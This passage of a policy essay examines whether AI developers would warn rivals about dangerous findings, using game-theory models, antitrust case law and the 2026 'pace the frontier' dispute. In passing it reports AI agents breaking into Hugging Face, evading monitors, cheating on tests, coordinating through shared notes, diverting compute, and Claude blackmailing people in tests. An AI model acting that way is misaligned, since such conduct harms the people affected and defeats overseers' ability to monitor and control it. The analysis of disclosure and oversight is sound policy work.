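They would keep some of this out of public view. Besides the worry about computing power, they note that an unfamiliar use of AI could give competitors ideas and that details of safeguards could expose weaknesses. Their answer is to publish a general summary and give the details to regulators and independent evaluators. They would start with four questions that they think carry little risk:

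- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

A company could answer all four questions without explaining how it made its models better at research. But competitors would see only the public summary. If one company's agents found a way around a monitor, its regulator might get a full account, while a rival using the same monitor might read only that the company monitors its agents' output.

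## Why would a developer warn a rival, and why would the rival believe it?

A developer risks less by leaving the methods out of a warning, but it still takes a risk. Describing a failure to a rival may damage the developer's reputation, help the rival and bring nothing in return. Unless a law requires the warning, the developer will send it only if it expects to gain more than it loses. The warning will do good only if the rival believes it.

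### What the sender gains and loses

The most obvious reason to warn a rival is that doing so may prevent a disaster. If one company's agents caused serious harm, customers and lawmakers might turn against the whole industry, and in the worst cases everyone would suffer. But each company would bear only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. Gan describes a similar problem, the "hazard externality", in which a lab benefits from speeding up because it arrives earlier, but bears only part of the risk it adds.

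The sender may also get help. After OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack, for example, the searches that followed turned up another break-in by OpenAI's models. Nobody had planned this exchange, but OpenAI might have learned of that break-in much later if it had kept quiet.

Finally, a company that gives warnings may receive some later. This matters less to a company that expects the next year or two to settle the race, because it doesn't expect to need its rivals' goodwill for long.

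The drawbacks come sooner, and they fall mostly on the sender. A developer that slows down to deal with the problem may lose its lead, and a lot of money depends on who is ahead. In July, about 40% of the stock market was tied to the story investors tell about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A developer that shares a dangerous finding may also hurt its reputation. After Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities in tests, many news articles vilified Claude. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about what AI companies don't publish, complained that the press was punishing Anthropic for being the only company open about such results.

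A warning also creates a dated record that the company knew about a problem, which could help someone suing it. But silence can cost more if the problem comes out anyway. The same essay gives the example of General Motors, which knew its ignition switches could shut off a moving car's engine but took about ten years to recall 2.5 million vehicles. It paid $625 million to settle 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government.

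A company can also free ride, spending less on finding problems itself because it expects its rivals to warn it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may delay launching a product to learn from a competitor's experience. They also show that competition can instead make companies launch too early when being first is very profitable, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

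### When do rivals share voluntarily?

Around 2000 the US government began encouraging competitors to use industry groups, called information sharing and analysis centers, to tell one another about hacking. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two companies deciding how much to tell such a group. Each company first chooses how much to spend on security and how much to share, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and then sets its prices.

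In this model, sharing affects sales in two ways. The more a company reveals, the more likely news of its breaches is to leak and drive customers away. Leaks were a worry in practice too. In 2003 the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT/CC, claiming that the centre had passed NGSS's flaw reports to third parties. But sharing can also increase sales, because customers have more confidence in a company when they know that competitors are telling it about attacks.

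Gal-Or and Ghose derived these results:

- Sharing encourages sharing. When one company shares more or spends more on security, the other does too.
- Companies share more when their products are close substitutes. Information from one company helps the other attract customers and raise its price, which lets the first raise its own price.
- Larger companies share more.
- If one company commits to sharing before the other decides, it shares more than it would if both chose at once, and both make more money.
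- Neither company shares everything, and both share less than would be best for the two of them together. The best level for society is higher still.

A company acting alone shares too little because it gives its own cost from leaks more weight than a planner who values the two companies' sales equally. The company's weight is 2*b₁*/*b₂* times the planner's, where *b₁* is the effect of a company's price on its own sales and *b₂* is the effect of its rival's price on those sales. Since *b₁* is larger than *b₂*, the multiplier is always above 2. If *b₁* is twice *b₂*, the company treats every dollar of leakage cost as four.

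This result doesn't mean that fierce competition will make AI developers share more. It depends on a stronger rival raising its prices, whereas in a race a stronger rival is a threat. It also depends on customers rewarding the companies for sharing, and customers can't reward warnings that are kept private. If news of one company's escaped agents made customers distrust everybody's agents, sharing could reduce demand, and then neither company in the model would share anything. The position of AI developers seems closer to another case Gal-Or and Ghose consider, in which sharing lowers the rival's cost for each sale. The rival then competes harder, so both companies have less reason to share.

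The undersharing probably does carry over, because it comes from each company ignoring most of the benefit to others. Gal-Or and Ghose also noticed that a company could join one of the real groups, listen to everyone else's reports and hold back its own, and this practical problem probably carries over too.

### Safety research that stays inside the companies

Makers of self-driving cars offer a more recent comparison. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study, found that these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. The data are expensive to collect and reveal a lot about how to make the cars safer, and interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good.

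*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that AI companies may have similar motives for what it calls "safety hoarding". A company might want to be the only one that customers consider safe, or the first to comply with a future law. It might also want to hide a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, since publishing the technique would invite people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

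People who have worked at OpenAI gave different accounts of how open it is about safety work. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of this work goes unpublished. Leo Gao said that most of its research on existential risk is published, but that colleagues might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Google DeepMind put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report that the essay cites. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that staff were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

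These few anecdotes don't establish that hoarding is common. The essay attributes most unpublished safety work to ordinary causes, such as lack of time. It also accepts that companies should withhold some results, including ways around safeguards and early findings that might cause a false alarm. A company that delays a paper for six months could still phone a rival about an urgent danger. But one former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. That is more worrying here, because many warnings describe problems without solutions.

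Readers of the essay also argued about whether keeping findings private would be profitable. One pointed out that customers have little reason to choose a vendor for slightly lowering the risk of a global catastrophe, since everyone shares that risk. The author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap. For example, an agent that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a warning sign and also wastes the customer's money.

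Both points seem right, and together they suggest that companies will be most reluctant to share findings that could improve their products. A reliable way to stop agents from cheating would make a product better, so the company that finds one has a commercial reason to keep it secret. It gains much less by withholding a bare warning that agents have started cheating in a new way.

### Why a rival might not believe a true warning

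A company in a race could benefit from frightening its competitors into slowing down, and the competitors know this. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies the resulting distrust.

In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each lab chooses whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both worry about losing their position in the race.

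The paper derives two results from this. The first is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means that something stays in its old state even after conditions have changed. Because the labs fear falling behind, they require too high a level of risk before they act, so even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. The second is that a lab can destroy trust in its evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

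These results show that distrust can lead a developer to ignore a true warning from a rival, but not how often this would happen. That depends on how much real companies would lose by acting on the warning and how much they distrust one another.

### An example with two developers

In an invented example, developers A and B would each lose 100 in a disaster. A developer that does a safety project loses 7, of which 3 goes to the project and 4 is the value of the race advantage it gives up. The risk of disaster is 10% if neither does the project, 8% if one does and 2% if both do.

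Acting costs each developer 7. If B does nothing, acting reduces A's expected loss from 10 to 8, a saving of 2. If B acts, acting reduces A's expected loss from 8 to 2, a saving of 6. Both savings are less than 7, so neither developer acts, whatever the other does. Yet if both acted, each would lose 9 in total instead of 10, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the risks are really 20%, 16% and 4%. Acting alone still isn't worthwhile, because it saves only 4. But if the other developer acts, joining in saves 12, so each will act if it expects the other to. The table shows each developer's expected loss, including the cost of acting:

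| Risk with no project, one or two | Neither acts | Only one acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 8%, 2% | 10 each | 15 for the one that acts, 8 for the other | 9 each |
| 20%, 16%, 4% | 20 each | 23 for the one that acts, 16 for the other | 11 each |

A discovers the higher risks and warns B. But B knows that A could gain from a false alarm. If the true risks were 10%, 8% and 2%, and B did the project while A quietly kept racing, A's expected loss would fall from 10 to 8 and B's would rise to 15. B therefore suspects that A has doubled the figures, and halves them. With the halved figures, B is back in the first case, where it won't do the project whatever A does. A can predict this, so it doesn't do the project either, even though it knows that the risk is 20%. Each developer has an expected loss of 20, when it would have been 11 if both had done the project.

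Joining A costs B 7 and saves it 12 if the warning is accurate, so B needed to believe only 7/12 of the warning, or about 58%, for joining to be worthwhile. B halved the figures, which put it just below that threshold.

The same numbers show how fear of falling behind raises the threshold for acting. Suppose the three risks always stay in the same proportion. The next table shows how high the risk with no project has to be before a developer will act:

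| | It expects its rival to act | It expects its rival not to act |
|---|---|---|
| Acting means forgoing a race advantage worth 4 | 12% | 35% |
| No race advantage is at stake | 5% | 15% |

If each developer expects the other to keep racing, both wait to act until the risk reaches 35%. Between 12% and 35%, they would be better off acting together, but neither wants to go first.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to keep a low threshold alone. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Jared Kaplan explained that restraint by one company wouldn't help if its rivals continued. Each company can reasonably make this argument, but if all of them do, none will pause.

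### What if the rival believes the warning and races anyway?

If the race advantage in the example were worth 10 instead of 4, B would lose 13 by acting and save only 12, so it wouldn't join in even if it fully believed the warning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. In that model, a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, therefore does little to slow the race. It could even speed the race up if a developer thinks better of its own project than of its rival's. The warning would work only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

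*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more hopeful. It models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the danger from getting ahead of safety research is low, they race. When it is high, they can hold back together, and endless racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome can last, so much depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too, but that is enough to make it race.

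The two papers differ mainly about what second place is worth. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that is behind still makes money, which it would lose in a disaster. Several AI developers now run large businesses side by side, which fits this model better. But someone who expects recursive self-improvement to give the first developer a permanent lead would find the other model more realistic. Unfortunately, evidence that automated research is accelerating could make people both more worried about a disaster and more convinced that only first place matters.

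### What would make a warning credible?

The best warning is one the rival can check itself. Anthropic didn't have to trust OpenAI's July announcement, for example, because it could search its own records. A developer can make such checks easier by sending a test that the rival can run on its own models and saying how many runs it took to see the problem.

A test that the rival can reproduce works best between developers at a similar level. A company that is a year behind may have no model capable of the behaviour described in a warning, so it learns little from a clean result. The rival best able to check a warning may therefore be the one with the most to gain from ignoring it. There may also be no simple test for a warning that research is accelerating, since each company measures its progress differently.

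An outsider might be able to check a warning that the rival can't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators could make internal progress visible before a company releases a model. An evaluator could also confirm that a warning was accurate without sharing the evidence behind it. But the rival would have to know what the evaluator could see, because an evaluator's agreement with a developer can leave out important matters, as METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did.

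It may be even more useful for an outsider to check what the sender does next. In the two-developer example, suppose A doubled the figures but both developers carry out the project. B's expected loss is then 9 instead of 10, so the lie leaves it slightly better off. The lie hurts B only if B carries out the project and A doesn't. B can therefore go ahead despite some doubt about the size of the risk, if it can be sure that A is doing the project too.

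People also tend to believe a statement that harms the person making it. This is hard to apply to AI companies, because a claim that a new model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that the labs have issued such warnings for years while their business has grown enormously. Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suspect that government intervention to slow AI down could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. An admission such as "our staff saw this in May and didn't understand it" is more convincing because it doesn't promote the company or its model.

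A company can go further and give something up to support its claim. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts ideas from the study of war to rivalry between states over powerful AI. Two of the signals it considers are sunk costs, which are losses a state takes whatever happens next, and tying hands, which means making a commitment that the state would suffer for breaking. OpenAI took on a sunk cost when it stopped training and using the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That made it easier to believe that the company was worried, though not necessarily that it had understood the problem. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be seen acting.

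It is harder for a developer to bind itself with a promise, because someone has to enforce it. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

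None of this solves selective disclosure, in which every result a company releases is true but the selection misleads. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's new agents can evade monitoring. A has a test that catches this behaviour 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If A runs the test once and reports an alarm, B should raise its estimate to about 67%. But suppose A ran 20 independent tests of the same quality and reported one alarm without mentioning the rest. Even if the agents couldn't evade monitoring, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so B should raise its estimate only to about 15%. If B can't tell how many tests A ran, it has to discount the warning even when A has been honest.

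A company can also select results that make a risk look smaller. If readers learn that the public and private versions of a report differ, as they did for Anthropic's August report, they have reason to discount the next reassuring report too.

A company can make its warnings more credible by reporting on a fixed schedule, with the same tests each time, whether the results are good or bad. It should name the tests in advance and say so if it drops one. It also helps to agree beforehand on how to score the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* offers a simplified procedure for doing this, based on a published argument about whether an AI system could be scheming. The company should start reporting before it has anything alarming to share, because a rival that has seen a year of ordinary results would have good reason to take an alarming one seriously.

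## Does competition law allow rivals to share these findings?

A developer that wants to warn a rival will probably ask its lawyers first, and they may advise against it. Judges and regulators have long been suspicious of private conversations between competitors, because price-fixing usually starts with one. For most warnings, US competition law (antitrust law) seems more permissive than the companies' caution suggests. It is much stricter about agreements to slow down, and much of the public argument in 2026 confused these agreements with warnings.

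### What Section 1 prohibits

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban almost any business deal, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

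- **Automatic illegality**, which lawyers call the *per se* rule. Judges condemn some agreements without asking whether they did any good, because agreements of that type so rarely help customers. The usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up a market and restricting output.
- **The rule of reason.** For most other agreements, the court studies the facts and asks whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

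Whether a court applies the *per se* rule or the rule of reason often decides the case. Under the *per se* rule, a plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed. The rule of reason also requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. Plaintiffs need expensive economic evidence to show this, and they often fail.

A claim that competitors colluded requires an agreement between them. A developer that stops training out of fear after a rival's warning has not agreed to anything, even if the rival stops too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a case can't proceed if it alleges only that companies behaved alike. But a court can infer an agreement, even without a signed contract, from what competitors said to each other and did afterwards.

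The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. A developer's customers could therefore sue it for sharing a warning even if the government had approved the sharing.

### How courts treat shared information

Courts developed most of the rules on exchanging information in cases about prices and pay.

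In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had most recently charged particular customers. Although they hadn't agreed on what to charge, the Supreme Court found the exchange illegal because a few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were interchangeable, and knowing each other's prices discouraged them from undercutting one another.

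*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) involved plasterboard makers that phoned competitors to check the discounts customers said they had been offered. The companies argued that another pricing law required them to check. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, but said that exchanging information is not automatically illegal because it can make a market more competitive. It said judges should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

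*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) gives the most useful list of what to look for. An employee sued 14 oil companies that had pooled detailed data on what they paid their staff, and a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed. An exchange is more suspicious if:

- a few companies dominate the market;
- the information is about the present or future and not the past;
- it is detailed enough to show what individual companies are doing;
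- the companies keep it to themselves and don't publish it;
- they meet to discuss it.

Sharing information is riskier under competition law when a market has few competitors, and there are very few frontier developers. But a typical warning is much less sensitive than a price list. A report that agents left notes for one another in a shared service describes a past technical event and doesn't help anyone decide what to charge.

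Publishing a warning reduces the legal risk of sharing it with competitors, but some findings are too dangerous to publish immediately. To limit its legal risk in those cases, a developer would have to rely on the warning being technical and on ending the embargo quickly.

### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it doubtful that judges would be lenient with a developer that could show its cooperation with rivals prevented a disaster. The society had banned its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in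 their profession.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that a court might reject a safety defence for a pause even under the rule of reason. A court could be more sympathetic to AI companies than the courts were to engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the companies' products. But a company's lawyer has to consider the cost of spending years in court to test that defence.

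This problem mostly affects agreements to slow down. A developer that sends a rival a test hasn't agreed to compete less, so it has no restraint on competition to justify. It can also explain the benefit in terms of competition, since a model that misbehaves less often is a better product. An agreement to slow down because racing is dangerous is much harder to defend, because that reason is an argument against competition.

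### From sending a test to agreeing on a delay

No court is known to have ruled on cooperation of this kind between AI developers. Applying the older cases gives roughly this order of risk:

| What the developer does | Probable legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a rival a test for a failure | low | a promise by both not to release models that fail |
| Describes an incident | low | launch dates, customers' names or details of an unreleased product |
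| Reveals how fast its research is going | low if published and about the past, moderate if private and current | company-by-company figures shared among a few rivals |
| Reveals its training plans | high if private | discussing what each company will do in response |
| Agrees to delay training | very high, possibly automatic illegality | a binding contract between the companies |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Felstead thinks this sort of testing, and sharing incident reports, probably wouldn't raise serious concerns under competition law. A test could become a problem if the leading companies used it to shut out a smaller competitor, for instance by persuading cloud providers not to serve anyone who hadn't passed.

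An incident report needs a little more care because it may describe an unreleased model, and a rival could then guess what the company is about to launch. The developer can usually remove the model's name and schedule without making the warning less useful. In the same edit, it can remove details that would give away its methods, so the editing protects its trade secrets and reduces its legal risk.

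Research speed is harder to classify. A developer runs little legal risk if it independently publishes a statement about the past, such as "Our research went 1.8 times as fast last quarter." But a rival that hears "We will start training in January with twice the computing power" learns how hard it will have to compete. If three companies exchanged such plans privately, each might decide that it didn't need to compete as hard.

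That might be the result people want for safety, and Gan's model predicts it when labs publish their capability findings immediately. But if the labs had agreed with one another to publish, a plaintiff could use the same result as evidence that the exchange weakened competition.

An agreed delay carries the most legal risk of these acts because it looks like a restriction on output. Felstead compared several versions of a pause. If each company decides alone to pause, the risk is small. If the companies sign a contract to stop when a model fails a test, there is a considerable risk that the contract would be automatically illegal. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which they each hire the same auditor, whose findings would trigger the pauses, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not be a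 conspiracy.

A pause works better if the companies notify one another, verify that everyone has stopped and penalise anyone who cheats, but all of those terms would help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme to slow research on pollution controls and delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. They had described the programme as cooperation for the public good, which helps explain why that description doesn't easily reassure antitrust lawyers.

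### When a warning becomes an offer

A developer could go from warning a rival to making an agreement with it in one phone call. If developer A tells developer B, "Our agents can evade this kind of monitor, and here is how to check yours," it has given a warning. If A adds, "We'll stop training if you do," it has made an offer. If B then stops, a jury could decide that B accepted the offer, even if B would have stopped anyway.

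This is awkward, because B may not start an expensive safety project unless it is sure that A is doing the same. But if A includes that assurance in its warning, the warning looks more like an agreement.

A can reduce the risk by deciding on its own response first and announcing it to everyone, without making it depend on what B does. OpenAI did something like this with its pause after the Hugging Face attack. B then makes its own decision and keeps a record of its reasons. This gives B less assurance than a contract would, since A can change its mind.

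### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. It extends to "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. If a company hears a rival's future plans and keeps competing, regulators can presume it used them unless it objected.

The article exempts cooperation that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and competition does not disappear. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions.

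In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. But the Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as designing a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could probably design a test together, but they couldn't legally agree on how hard each would try to do well on it.

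European officials don't seem eager to make an exception. The EU's antitrust chief says competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A US waiver wouldn't bind the European Commission, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar one.

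### What security sharing relied on

Companies that wanted to warn competitors about hackers had the same fears, and the US government dealt with them in three steps.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, planned a programme for exchanging information about cyberattacks and weaknesses. It asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In October 2000 the department said it did not intend to challenge the programme. The exchange would be limited to physical and computer security, and the institute would forbid discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation.

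Those conditions fit AI developers quite well. They would allow developers to share a test or an account of an incident, but not training plans, which are about future products.

The second step was a general policy statement by the Justice Department and FTC. By 2014 the agencies had found that lawyers were still advising companies not to share information about threats. They announced that they did not consider antitrust law "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

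The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" or help one another with a threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing or exchanging prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) says that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but made companies far more certain of it.

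That certainty has since weakened. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. In July the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) still described protection for sharing cyber threats as current law. A developer that wants to rely on the Act should check that Congress has renewed it again.

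The Act would cover only some AI behaviour even when in force. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could probably have relied on it to tell Anthropic which software flaw the agents had exploited and what the intrusion looked like. The Act fits a report that agents were cheating on tests less well, unless the cheating involved breaking into something. A measurement showing that research has accelerated isn't a cyber threat. Just Security concludes that the Act doesn't cover the current risks from AI, which seems slightly too strong for break-ins but right for most other dangerous findings.

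### What replaced the withdrawn guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and FTC also published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and encouraged businesses to read the statutes and court decisions instead, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*.

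In February 2026 the DOJ and FTC asked the public what new guidelines on collaboration between competitors should say (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance on AI safety in particular. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By August they had issued nothing about cooperation on AI security.

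The old guidelines wouldn't have helped frontier developers much. One safety zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and the leading developers hold far more. Another covered joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. A group that included most of the frontier developers might not leave three outside it.

Companies have two other options. They can notify the government of a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A court must then use the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount. But this protection depends on a contract and excludes most restrictions on output. Companies can also request a business review letter, as the power industry did, or an FTC advisory opinion.

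Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. However, the Electric Power Research Institute got approval for a whole programme in advance, instead of asking about each message. AI developers could do the same for a standing arrangement to exchange tests and incident reports. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

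### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that companies slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly that summer, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's.
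2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, which creates no antitrust problem, but limits on the rate of progress could create one. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support, and asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

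OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly said that his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Two days after the essay, he said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

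On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

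The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because sincere concern is not a defence after *Professional Engineers*.

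These accounts date from the days after the filing, so they describe the plaintiffs' allegations, not court rulings. If the companies ask for dismissal, much will depend on what Altman accepted. A promise to admit evaluators doesn't restrict anyone's output, and public support for slowing down is not obviously an agreement to slow down. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed.

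The lawsuit could discourage warnings even if it fails. If it gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages to one another. An engineer may decide not to email a warning to a competitor if she thinks a lawyer might read it.

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competition (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior US official was less dismissive, saying that enforcers needed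 to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts in November. The most common answer was that companies don't need an exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several respondents thought existing law was enough, and at least one was open to an exemption.

The Chamber didn't say who held each view or how many did. It also asked only about companies that agree to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts might have answered differently about a company sending a rival a test.

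### The case for an exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that only Congress can protect companies from antitrust suits by private plaintiffs and state governments. If *Professional Engineers* prevents courts from weighing safety against competition, legislators should weigh them instead.

Antitrust worries do seem to have stopped some useful conversations. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, testified about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify foreign companies doing this to them, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. The companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate on this, so it's plausible that legal fears held them back.

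A bill introduced in both houses on 23 July would address this. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including AI that escapes oversight. It also covers AI that improves itself autonomously, if this creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers. It treats sharing and delaying separately:

- **Sharing.** Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith and exclusively for security purposes. A company that receives information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it.
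- **Delaying.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI, exclusively to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction.

In either case, a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it qualified. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that didn't qualify, or that was likely to increase the risks overall.

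Just Security's article argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, though its writers helped to shape the bill. The safeguards on sharing look reasonable, except that the bill's list of exclusions omits exchanges of plans for future competition, which the 2015 Act explicitly refused to protect. A company might therefore argue that it could privately tell a rival when it planned to train its next model, as long as it gave a security reason.

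The bill's section on delays is looser. Companies would notify the Justice Department of a delay but wouldn't need its approval. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. It also exempts the notice from public disclosure, so customers might not learn that the leading companies had agreed to hold back their products.

### The case for guidance only

If sharing tests and incident reports is already legal, companies need reassurance more than a new law. The agencies could offer that reassurance much faster than Congress could pass a law, and could update it as the technology changes. For example, they could say they won't challenge exchanges of technical safety information that leave out prices, customers, launch dates and training plans.

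One expert in the Chamber's survey worried that Congress would write a law based on political compromises or technical assumptions that would soon be outdated. Another wanted prompt business review letters, and warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that weaken competition.

The main objection to agency guidance is that it does not bind private plaintiffs. Companies were still worried after the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, and Congress acted 20 months later. Still, a judge might give some weight to the agencies' view that a practice is harmless, and a cautious lawyer could show the guidance to the board.

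### The case for neither

Companies have plenty of other reasons to keep quiet about their failures, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". But if antitrust risk is only an excuse, removing it may not produce many more warnings.

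Critics also distrust the people asking for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic proposed a slowdown while it was winning the race. A slowdown then would help preserve its lead, whatever Amodei's motives were.

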